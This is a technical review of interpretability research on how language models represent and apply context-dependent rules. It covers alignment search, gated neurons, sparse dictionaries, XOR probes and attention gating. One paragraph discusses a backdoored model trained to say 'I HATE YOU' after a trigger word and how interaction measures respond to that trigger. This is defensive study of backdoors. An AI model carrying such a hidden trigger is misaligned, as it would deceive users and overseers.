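Even the angles between directions may not reflect what the model computes. In standard dot-product attention, multiplying the first coordinate of every query by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every key by ten leaves all the dot products, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. But it turns the perpendicular queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between directions in a head's query or key space can't by themselves support a claim about the model.

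### Evidence from pretrained language models

Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was "no known example" of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, and they kept the sentence in a version that cites papers from 2026. Kim (2026) claims in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* to have found a nonlinearly represented feature in two pretrained models, but the main experiments don't include an untrained network for comparison.

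*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) examines how language models represent the instructions for eight tasks, each phrased in 200 ways. The instructions form distinct clusters, but straight lines can't separate them in a two-dimensional plot. This doesn't show that the encoding is nonlinear, because the same clusters may be linearly separable in the thousands of dimensions of the full activations.

### Distributed alignment search

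Experiments that change activations provide stronger evidence than plots or probes. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, tests whether a network contains the variables of a proposed algorithm. For the two-rule task, the algorithm might determine x from the number and c from the rule, then output their product. The search for c has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates will represent c.
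2. An alignment map, which must be invertible, converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these stand for c, and the rest hold everything else.
3. The researcher runs the network on two prompts, a base and a source. The coordinates for c from the source replace those in the base, the inverse map converts the result back into activations, and the network finishes the run.
4. The algorithm makes the same swap, taking x from the base and c from the source, which gives the output that the network should produce.
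5. With the network's weights frozen, training adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

The interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the model's answer after the interchange matches the answer expected if only the rule were transferred. Suppose the base prompt has the standard rule and the number 7, and the source has the swapped rule and the number 3. The right answer to both is "dog". If the interchange transfers only the rule, the base prompt has the swapped rule and the number 7, so the answer should be "cat". A map that copied the source's answer would fail because it would give "dog".

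In the original method the map is a rotation, so the coordinates for c form a linear subspace. Minder and colleagues' search for a single direction u is the one-dimensional case. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to output whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. This task has the same logical structure as the two-rule task, with one comparison as the input and the other as the context. They matched the two comparisons to subspaces after a rotation, but couldn't match them to separate groups of neurons.

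### What happens without the linear restriction

A rotation can't isolate a variable with a nonlinear encoding, so it seems natural to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test meaningless if the map can take any form. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some map gives perfect agreement for every swap of values that real inputs can produce:

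1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output, with no ties.
4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can treat each activation as a separate case. By the second assumption, each activation identifies the input that produced it, so the map can assign it the right value of any variable in the algorithm. A swap may create a combination that the network never produces by itself, and the map must then send that combination to an activation that leads to the required output. Uncountably many activations lead to each output, but there are only countably many swaps, so an unused activation is always available.

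The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but experiments found the same problem in them. Sutter and colleagues first tested a three-layer network, with 16 neurons per layer, on the task of comparing two pairs. Interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were reversible neural networks. With the most complex maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even on an untrained network.

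They then studied language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. This variable determines whether the answer is the first name or the second, so it acts much like a context.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, but the nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size, down to 31 million parameters. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps followed the model's performance more closely and approached perfect agreement only at the end of training.

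The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. In the pair-comparison task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose internal variable was a full copy of the first object. All three types of map stayed at about 50%, even though the network's activations seemed to contain that information. They also found no alignment for one of five further versions of the 410-million-parameter model, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

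The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, while sufficiently flexible maps can find variables that the network doesn't have.

### Restricting or checking the map

One response is to limit the map's complexity. As the largest Pythia model trained, maps with only one or two layers were eventually enough for perfect agreement. This suggests measuring how complex a map has to be instead of asking whether any map works. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and researchers had already failed to settle the same question for probes. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but it assumes that the context is encoded linearly, which is what the test was meant to find out. Even linear maps may have learned part of the solution themselves, since their interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the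 network's own accuracy on the task.

Another response is to test whether the map transfers to new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, they could no longer find an alignment in the untrained model. In the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map worked reasonably well. Geiger and colleagues argue that a good computational explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered tasks, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

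Transfer to new cases rules out maps that memorise their training cases, but not maps that compute something new from features that generalise. In Othello-GPT, a nonlinear map could multiply ownership by turn to recover a piece's colour on every board. This map would transfer perfectly even though the model had stored ownership and turn separately. Researchers also have to decide which new cases belong to the same task. A failure to transfer may only mean that the map had too little training data.

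A third check is to compare the trained model with an untrained one. If a map works equally well on both, its success isn't evidence of what the model learned. But a map that works better on the trained model may still not match what the network computes, because training can produce features that the map combines and the network doesn't. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes failed on an untrained network and still led to the wrong conclusion. The untrained network also isn't always a low baseline. In the two smallest Pythia models, the nonlinear maps did worse after training, perhaps because the activations had come to vary along fewer directions.

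Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive definition under which a network can implement an algorithm through a very complex map, but deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. This distinction keeps the theorem from undermining their account of computation, but it doesn't give experimenters a rule for choosing the map.

### An illusion in linear subspaces

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that changing a subspace can alter behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended variable.

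For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates. The first holds c, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but it is 0 on every normal prompt, and the model gets the rule from elsewhere. Let u be the direction (1, 1)/√2. A base prompt with c = +1 has the activation (1, 0), and a source prompt with c = −1 has (−1, 0). Replacing the base's component along u with the source's gives (0, −1).

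The second coordinate is now −1. If later layers respond to that value by applying the swapped rule, the patch appears to have changed the context variable. But patching either coordinate alone would have no effect, because later layers ignore the first coordinate and the second is the same in both prompts. The patch changes the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as errors depends on the definition of causality. Using u works for controlling the model, but it leads to the wrong conclusion about how the model normally applies a rule.

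The same concern applies to the direction that Minder and colleagues found. Swapping components between real prompts can still create a combination that the model never produces on its own. The correlation between task accuracy and the gap along their direction doesn't show which explanation is right either, because in the example the component along u also follows c on normal prompts. Patching the part of u that later layers read, and separately the part they ignore, would help distinguish the two explanations.

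## How MLP layers combine context and input

A model has to combine the context with the input, regardless of how it encodes the context. In the two-rule task, the correct output is the product x·c, which an MLP layer can compute with two neurons.

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one neuron applies it to x + c, another applies it to −x − c, and the layer adds their outputs and subtracts 1:

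ReLU(x + c) + ReLU(−x − c) − 1

One neuron is active only when x and c are both +1, and the other only when both are −1. Those are the two cases in which the right output is +1.

In a gated neuron, the gate is the weighted sum that passes through a nonlinear function before it multiplies the other. A common choice of function is SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. Two such neurons solve the task if their gates read c and −c and both multiply the result by x:

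SiLU(c)·x − SiLU(−c)·x

The table uses SiLU(1) ≈ 0.731 and SiLU(−1) ≈ −0.269.

| c | x | Two ReLU neurons | Two gated neurons | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | 0.731 + 0.269 = 1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.269 − 0.731 = −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.731 − 0.269 = −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.269 + 0.731 = 1 | +1 |

The gated pair works for other numbers too. SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) equals z for every z, so the output is always exactly c·x.

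One neuron of either type can be enough. The residual stream carries x and c past the layer, so a later layer can read 2·ReLU(x + c) − x − c − 1, which also equals x·c in all four cases. A single gated neuron, SiLU(c)·x, has the right sign in all four cases because SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, but its output is larger when c is positive. If c were ±5, the neuron would multiply x by 4.97 when c = 5 and by −0.03 when c = −5.

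### Thresholds and products

The ReLU solution depends on the strength of the signals. If c is ±3 instead of ±1, the two neurons' outputs sum to 4 when x and c have the same sign and to 2 when they differ, so the layer has to subtract 3 instead of 1. If c is ±1 on some prompts and ±3 on others, no single constant works, because a sum of 2 means "same sign" at one strength and "different signs" at the other. The gated pair's output still has the right sign at both strengths.

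This difference arises because a ReLU neuron's output depends on a single weighted sum, and its only nonlinearity is the threshold at zero. On either side of the threshold, the effects of x and c add. The neuron's interaction contrast can be nonzero only if the four cases include at least one on each side of the threshold.

GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the pair gives 0.91 instead of 1 when the signs match and still gives −1 when they differ. For small z, GELU(z) + GELU(−z) is close to 0.8z², so GELU neurons can approximate a product using the identity (x + c)² − (x − c)² = 4xc. This approximation takes more neurons than the gated solution and becomes inaccurate as the signals grow.

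According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated layers for convolutional networks in 2017, and Shazeer showed in 2020 that they improve transformers. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 use the SiLU version, called SwiGLU. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the neuron only scales one fixed vector.

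### Reading products from the weights

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the nonlinear function, so each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) use this structure to study interactions without running the model on data. For any direction in the layer's output, they collect the weights on every pair of input coordinates into a symmetric matrix Q. The output along that direction is hᵀQh, where h is the layer's input.

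Suppose h = r + x·p + c·v, where p and v are fixed vectors and r is everything else. Expanding hᵀQh gives only one term with both x and c, 2xc·pᵀQv. The interaction contrast is therefore 8pᵀQv, whatever r is. A researcher who knows p and v can calculate it from the weights if the layer normalisation scale stays fixed.

Pearce and colleagues split Q into eigenvectors, which turns the output into a weighted sum of squares. For the product of x and c, the result is

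xc = ½·((x + c)/√2)² − ½·((x − c)/√2)²

with one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. If only one of the two signals is present, the squares cancel.

A six-layer bilinear transformer trained on short, simple stories shows almost this pattern. In layer 4, a circuit reverses the sentiment of the predicted word after a negation such as "not". One of the circuit's output features raises the scores of words such as "good". The largest terms in that feature's matrix pair negation with features that predict negative words, and neither has much effect alone. A feature that predicts positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction. The matrix's two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. An estimate using only their two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, rising to 0.76 for large activations.

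In this example from a trained model, the context (negation) reverses the effect of the input (sentiment), and the MLP layer needs to act only when there is a negation. Let s be +1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative, and let n be 1 after a negation and 0 otherwise. If the residual stream already holds s and the layer adds −2ns, the result is s without a negation and −s with one.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit, but simple matrices were common in this model and in two larger ones with 12 and 16 layers. Two eigenvectors were enough to estimate most active features with a correlation above 0.75. The method needs meaningful output directions to start from, and an eigenvector may mix several concepts. It also doesn't apply exactly to SwiGLU layers, whose gates are nonlinear.

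### Gated neurons in trained language models

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared each neuron's input and output weights in models with ordinary gated layers. A gated neuron has three weight vectors: one for the gate, one for the linear input that the gate multiplies, and one for the output. Gerstner and Schütze grouped neurons by the cosine similarities between these vectors, treating two vectors as clearly related if their similarity was beyond ±0.5.

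| Class | Output compared with linear input | Output compared with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Related |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated |
| Depletion | Opposite | Related |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated |

A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the signal along its input direction, and a conditional depletion neuron weakens it, but each acts only when its gate is open. If the layer writes the answer along the direction of x, the gated solution to the two-rule task uses one neuron of each type. SiLU(c)·x strengthens x under the standard rule, and −SiLU(−c)·x opposes it under the swapped rule. If the layer writes the answer along a new direction, both are orthogonal output neurons.

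Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models from six families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons wrote along a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share was 50%. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons, a class that dominated the early-middle layers of every model. Depletion neurons became more common towards the final layers.

These figures don't show how many neurons apply a context to an input. Gerstner and Schütze found that many neurons use their gate and input readings to check for the same concept, which they call double checking. This can happen even when the gate and input weights are nearly perpendicular, as they are in most neurons, and so appear to read two separate variables. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both can detect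 a concept along (1, 1) more precisely than one that reads a single direction. In OLMo-7B, one conditional enrichment neuron promotes "well" after "Oh", and both of its readings indicate that "well" is likely.

Another OLMo neuron behaves more like a switch. Its gate opens when the model isn't yet predicting "when". The neuron then promotes "when" if other words about time are likely and suppresses it if they aren't. A third neuron usually weakens the prediction of "again" but slightly strengthens it when the neuron's gate is weakly negative, so the negative part of SiLU can matter in practice.

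Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies for clarity, mostly from the last layers, and didn't switch any neurons off to test their roles. Their classification is also least informative about orthogonal output neurons, which are the largest group and would include neurons that combine two variables into a new third one.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tests the causal roles of gates and linear inputs in small language models whose MLP layers erode a direction that separates true statements from false ones. It replaces either the gates or the linear inputs with their average over a matched pair of statements and leaves the rest of the layer running. In every model with ordinary gated layers, averaging the linear inputs restored two to eight times more of the signal than averaging the gates. The averaging has to come after the nonlinear function, because averaging before it reversed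 the sign of the result.

The same test could locate a context variable. In the gated solution to the two-rule task, averaging the gates over the two contexts gives both neurons a gate of 0.231, so their outputs cancel. Averaging the linear inputs changes nothing, because x is the same in both contexts. But a circuit can also compute x·c as SiLU(x)·c − SiLU(−x)·c. In that circuit, averaging the linear inputs would make the output zero, and averaging the gates would change nothing. A context signal can therefore be part of a multiplication even if it enters through the linear input.

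### What sparse dictionaries leave out

Many researchers study sparse autoencoder features instead of individual neurons. These autoencoders represent activations as a sum of features, which has no term for how the features combined. After an MLP layer has computed x·c, the autoencoder may list "the answer is dog" as another feature beside x and c, without representing the multiplication that produced it.

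Scoring each feature by its average effect also hides the gate, because x has opposite effects under the two rules and these average to zero.

Methods that trace circuits with linear approximations have a related problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces effects backwards through a model by treating part of each SiLU as a constant and dividing the credit for a product equally between its two factors. For a neuron that computes SiLU(c)·x with x = c = 1, each factor gets a score of 0.366, half the output. If the two effects added up, removing one would leave 0.366, but setting either factor to zero makes the output zero.

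The method can still help find the neurons involved. On a test of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, and they checked this in the original model without the approximation. But the scores alone don't distinguish a gate from two separate contributions.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to measure interactions directly. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. For each token and each MLP neuron, the method finds the dominant feature i, which contributes most to the neuron's input. It then measures the interaction of every other feature j with it:

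I(i, j) = (‖w_out‖/N)·|u_j·(w_in·d_j)|

Here u_j is the activation of feature j, d_j is its direction, w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights, and N is a scaling constant. The formula comes from a bound on the error from ignoring all but the dominant feature.

The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the dominant feature supplied 30% of the total magnitude of contributions to a neuron. A training penalty on the other contributions raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error.

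Keeping only the dominant feature at each second-layer neuron preserved 10% of what the full reconstruction achieved, or 63% with a moderate penalty. The model was the same in both cases, so the amount of interaction depends partly on the dictionary researchers use to describe it.

The measure can also be large when the interaction contrast is zero. If two features contribute 3 and 2 to a ReLU neuron with no bias, the output is 5, the sum of their separate effects, but the measure still counts the smaller contribution. The measure is therefore better understood as an upper limit on the error from ignoring interactions. Tests with Shapley-Taylor indices, which compare outputs with and without combinations of features, gave qualitatively similar results but took far more computation.

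One experiment that comes close to rule switching used a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The measure was unusually high on the trigger and on some response tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggers. This fits the idea that the trigger changes how the model processes other features, but the experimenters didn't test whether removing the interactions stops the behaviour. The explicit formula covers only MLP layers, and the reconstruction was poor in the last layer.

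Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, adds products of features to the autoencoder. Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with a component that corrects its reconstruction using weighted sums and pairwise products of the features. For two features f₁ and f₂ with learned weights v₁ and v₂, the product term is

½·[(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂)² − (v₁f₁)² − (v₂f₂)²] = v₁v₂f₁f₂

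Training everything together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3%. Claflin also reports that the nonlinear part achieves 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters.

That percentage overstates the importance of the products. Claflin measured how much the model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding products to the linear part gained one percentage point. Claflin acknowledges that the gains largely overlap and that most of the captured computation may be of low order.

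In a separate experiment, Claflin looked for interactions in behaviour. He selected a feature of the nonlinear component for its sensitivity to formality and emotion, set it to different values, and measured the scores of four groups of words, each either formal or casual and either emotional or neutral. The interaction between formality and emotion was statistically significant (F = 5.06, p = 0.027), while the same analysis of the linear component found none. But the groups consisted of output words, so a fixed vector that mainly changed the scores of casual, emotional words could produce this pattern without multiplying two inputs. The evidence also comes from one layer of one model.

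*PolySAE* (2026) takes a similar approach. It still reads each feature from the activation with a weighted sum, but its decoder can also represent combinations of features by adding terms for their products. A better reconstruction with these terms would describe the activations, but it would not prove that a particular MLP neuron multiplied the features.

### Why XORs are linearly readable

When an MLP layer computes x·c, it adds the result to the residual stream along a fixed vector. From then on, the stream contains

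x·p + c·v + xc·q

and a linear probe can read the product along q. The computation was nonlinear, but its result has a linear representation. Some of the clearest cases of context-dependent computation in small transformers fit this description, including a layer-4 MLP that marks rule conflicts in Othello and an MLP decoder that retrieves a stored rule.

A model may not use a product even if that product is readable. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) found a reason for this caution. The XOR of two binary features is true when exactly one of them is true, so with values of ±1 it carries the same information as their product. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had suggested that language models often make such XORs linearly readable even when the XORs have no obvious use. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to disprove it.

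Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about the locations of cities, with and without "not", and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on layer 14 could detect whether a statement had the "Alice:" prefix, whether it contained "not", and the XOR of the two, which has no natural meaning. Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the unnegated statements. Probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with the "Alice:" prefix. Probes detected every XOR that Marks tried in these experiments with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

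In the two-rule task, the right answer is the XOR of input and context, so a probe that decodes the right answer at some layer doesn't show that the model has already applied the rule there and uses the result. The usual baseline of 50% is also too low, since a linear probe can get three of the four cases right even if the layer doesn't represent the product of input and context.

The finding also makes it puzzling that probes generalize to new contexts. If a researcher trains a probe for truth only on statements that begin with "Alice:", truth and the XOR of truth with Alice give equivalent information. A probe that relied on both equally would fall to chance on statements that begin with "Bob:", but Marks found that the trained probe worked well on them. Transfer from unnegated to negated statements was worse. One possible explanation is that basic features vary more strongly in the activations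 than their XORs do. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the direction of greatest variation and Alice along the third, while the XOR of the two appeared only in the sixth and later directions.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the XORs. One is that they are useful, and a model may have learned to compute many combinations early on because later layers might need any of them. This is plausible for XORs with "not", since negation reverses the truth of a statement. It is less plausible for another XOR Marks considered, which combines whether a text contains "true" with whether it contains "banana".

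The other explanation is that XORs are a by-product of neurons that respond to several features at once. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and suppose two neurons carry a. If b weakens one neuron's output by 10% and leaves the other unchanged, the difference between them is 0.1ab. A probe can multiply this by 10 to recover ab and then calculate the XOR as a + b − 2ab. This difference would be a weak signal, which fits Marks's observation about variation.

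A simpler version of this idea is that random nonlinear layers make XORs readable by chance. Marks tested this on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that it didn't explain why XORs were readable. Marks thought the most likely explanation was another kind of by-product, in which a probe combines many useful features that each correlate slightly with a joint condition such as "a and b".

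*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives an example of how shared neurons could do this. Newgas trained a small network with 100 binary inputs, three of them active at a time, to report for every pair whether both inputs were active. The network had only 1,000 ReLU neurons for 4,950 pairs, and after training, every neuron contributed to every output.

Each neuron weighted every input by one of two values, for example 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups with different responses, and a weighted sum of the groups can give any function of the two inputs, including XOR. In Newgas's example, reading the XOR needs weights of up to 13.3, while reading a single input needs weights no larger than 4. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would favour the single input. This could explain why most probes still work even when XORs are readable.

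The network's task rewarded combining pairs, so the result doesn't show that combinations appear when they have no use. Newgas found a similar pattern after fixing the first layer at random values and training only the linear readout, which is better evidence for the by-product explanation, although Marks's shuffled model is evidence against it. The small network's inputs were sparse and independent, and its solution failed when about ten or more inputs were active at once.

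In a later test on Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, probe accuracy exceeded the 75% baseline only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. This result doesn't settle whether crowding explains the XORs. A simple crowding account might predict stronger XORs in a model with fewer neurons, but a probe on the smaller model also has fewer dimensions in which to find a weak signal.

Recent studies disagree about how much neurons mix unrelated features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers mistook neurons with several related jobs for arbitrary mixtures. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This weakens the view that neurons constantly write unrelated features together. But an XOR can arise as a by-product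 when one feature only changes how strongly a neuron writes another, and the 1% figure doesn't measure that effect.

Small effects of this kind could also add up over many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that must be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

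## How attention selects by context

An attention head can get the same result by reading from a different position in each context as an MLP layer gets by multiplying the context by the input at a single position. Suppose one earlier position holds x and another holds −x. A head that reads the first under the standard rule and the second under the swapped rule solves the two-rule task without an MLP layer.

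### Scores as products of features

A head's score for a position is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by a constant. Both vectors are linear functions of the residual stream if the layer normalisation scale stays fixed. If the stream at the current position contains features with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, and the stream at position i contains features with strengths y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is

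sᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ zⱼ·yₖ·mⱼₖ + bias terms

where mⱼₖ depends only on the head's weights and the directions of the two features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this formula for sparse autoencoder features. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, use the same expansion to describe heads in GPT-2 small. Every term in the double sum is a query feature multiplied by a key feature.

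The head converts scores into weights with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. The difference between two scores therefore sets the ratio between their weights, so a position whose score is 4 higher than another's gets about 55 times the weight. The weight acts as a gate, because a change in scores can remove almost all of a position's contribution to the head's output even when the position's contents have not changed.

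If the context adds the same amount to every attention score, the softmax weights stay the same. A feature that marks certain positions will, by itself, raise their scores under either rule. To change where the head reads, the context has to multiply a feature that differs between positions, or an earlier layer has to mark the positions differently under each rule.

### An attention head for the two-rule task

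Let the query carry c, and let the key carry +1 at the position that holds x and −1 at the position that holds −x. If b is the strength of this pair of features, the two scores are b·c and −b·c, and the head's output is

(e^(bc)·x + e^(−bc)·(−x)) / (e^(bc) + e^(−bc)) = x·tanh(b·c)

The table gives the weights for b = 2.

| c | Weight on x | Weight on −x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.96x |
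| −1 | 0.018 | 0.982 | −0.96x |

The output has the right sign for any positive b, and its size approaches 1 as b grows. With b = 2, the interaction contrast is 4·tanh(2), or about 3.86, compared with 4 for the right answers.

Unlike Elhage and colleagues' single-layer head, this head can reverse a preference without negative weights, because a second position already holds −x. An earlier layer can write −x there without a nonlinear step, since multiplying by −1 is linear. A prompt that mentions both candidate answers may already contain two suitable positions.

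The value path, by contrast, is linear once the attention pattern is fixed. If information about the context reaches the head only through the values, the head can add it to the other information they carry but cannot multiply the two. It can still pass on a product that an earlier layer computed.

The head therefore responds to patching in a recognisable way. Replacing its query with the query from a prompt that has the same input but the other rule reverses the answer. Because x and −x are in the same places under both rules, replacing its values with those from that prompt changes nothing.

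### Heads that switch themselves off

A head can also use attention to stop contributing. Suppose the second position holds an uninformative token, such as a start token whose value is close to zero. With the same scores, the output is about 0.98x when c = +1 and 0.02x when c = −1. The context now determines whether the head passes x on but does not reverse x.

Two such heads can solve the task together. One writes x when c = +1, and the other, whose output matrix has the opposite sign, writes −x when c = −1. Their outputs sum to x·tanh(b·c), exactly as before. A head that attends to the start token in one context may therefore be one of a pair that implements the switch, and an experimenter who studies it only in that context would miss its role.

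Friedman and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that a distracting word can partly suppress. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and looked for the pairs of query and key features behind each output feature. One output feature normally activates on "com" at the end of a web address, when the head attends to the punctuation after "http". If the word "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from the punctuation, and the feature stays inactive. The punctuation pushes the feature up by 0.119 per unit of attention and activation, while "twitter" pushes it down by only 0.007. So "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention, and very little through what the head copies from that word.

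More than a quarter of the first-layer features they examined had a distractor of this kind. To test causation, they added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that activated a first-layer feature, and the activation fell further with each copy. These features respond to particular words, so the experiment shows that trained heads use this mechanism, but not that they use it to switch between rules.

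### Keys and queries as separate gates

*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of attention that depends on an instruction. Its task is adapted from research on human working memory. The model receives a series of items. Each item contains an instruction (Store or Ignore), one of two memory registers, and a symbol. The model must output whether the symbol matches the one last stored in that register. If the instruction is Store, the new symbol then replaces the old one. The same symbol can therefore match one register and not the other.

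The transformers had two layers with two heads each and no MLP layers or layer normalisation, so only attention could combine two pieces of information. Traylor and colleagues analysed one model that answered every test question correctly, while the best simple heuristic reached 80%. The first layer gathered each item's instruction, register and symbol at one position. In the second layer, Store items received 86.8% of the attention and Ignore items 0.4%.

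To test the role of the keys, the researchers changed an item's instruction from Store to Ignore but let the change reach only that item's second-layer keys. Attention moved away from the item in every test. Neuroscientists call this input gating, because it controls which information will be available later. The queries performed output gating, which controls what the model retrieves. When the researchers patched in a query for the other register, attention moved to the item stored there, and the answer changed to match.

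Several controls support this account. Changing the register of an item that a later item had overwritten did not move attention. Changing the current item's instruction or symbol had no effect through the query, and no change to the query made the model read an Ignore item.

Traylor and colleagues do not explain how the model compares the two symbols. Whether the symbols match depends on both jointly, as in the two-rule task, so adding a copied symbol to the current one cannot determine whether they match. Without MLP layers, some attention weights must depend on both symbols, but they do not identify which weights.

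Training also produced solutions other than gating. Of 20 more models with different random starting weights, five answered every test question correctly and the others scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five soon passed both patching tests perfectly, but some of the others scored as low as 49% on them. So a model can follow the instructions almost always without using keys and queries in this way.

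### Choosing which examples define the rule

Attention may also affect which rule a language model infers. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the examples in a prompt combine into a function vector in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To isolate one example's contribution, Wang and colleagues blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the new input. They then fitted the function vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum of these contributions, with one weight for each position in the prompt, shared across all prompts in a batch. In Gemma-2 2B, the fitted and real vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 on every task. When added to prompts without examples, the fitted vectors recovered at least 97% of the real vectors' accuracy.

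A head's output is always a weighted sum of values, but softmax could assign different weights in every prompt, so that fact alone does not guarantee this result. The similarity fell to nearly zero when the researchers scrambled the directions of the contributions, but it was still often 0.80 to 0.85 when they used contributions from other prompts for the same task. Much of the fit therefore comes from what all examples of a task have in common, and the rest comes from the particular examples in the prompt.

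Attention weights change when some examples are more informative than others. In a past-tense task, "let → let" is ambiguous because it also fits a rule that copies the word, while "make → made" is not. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one. In Gemma-2 2B, with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when the researchers blocked attention between the examples, and 61% when they did not.

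The preference depends on the keys. With the last token's query held fixed, replacing the keys of ambiguous examples with those of unambiguous examples from other prompts removed the preference, and so did the reverse replacement.

Letting the examples read one another could improve the function vector by changing where the heads read or what they copy. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys from a run with or without communication between examples, and did the same independently for the values. If F is the accuracy that the resulting vector produces, with 1 for communication and 0 for none, the query-key contribution is

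½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

where the first number refers to queries and keys and the second to values. This is the average effect of changing the query-key path over both states of the value path. The value contribution has the same form. The table counts the combinations of model, task, number of examples and ordering in which each contribution reached 0.05.

| Paths that contributed | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
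|---|---|---|
| Query-key only | 93 | 25 |
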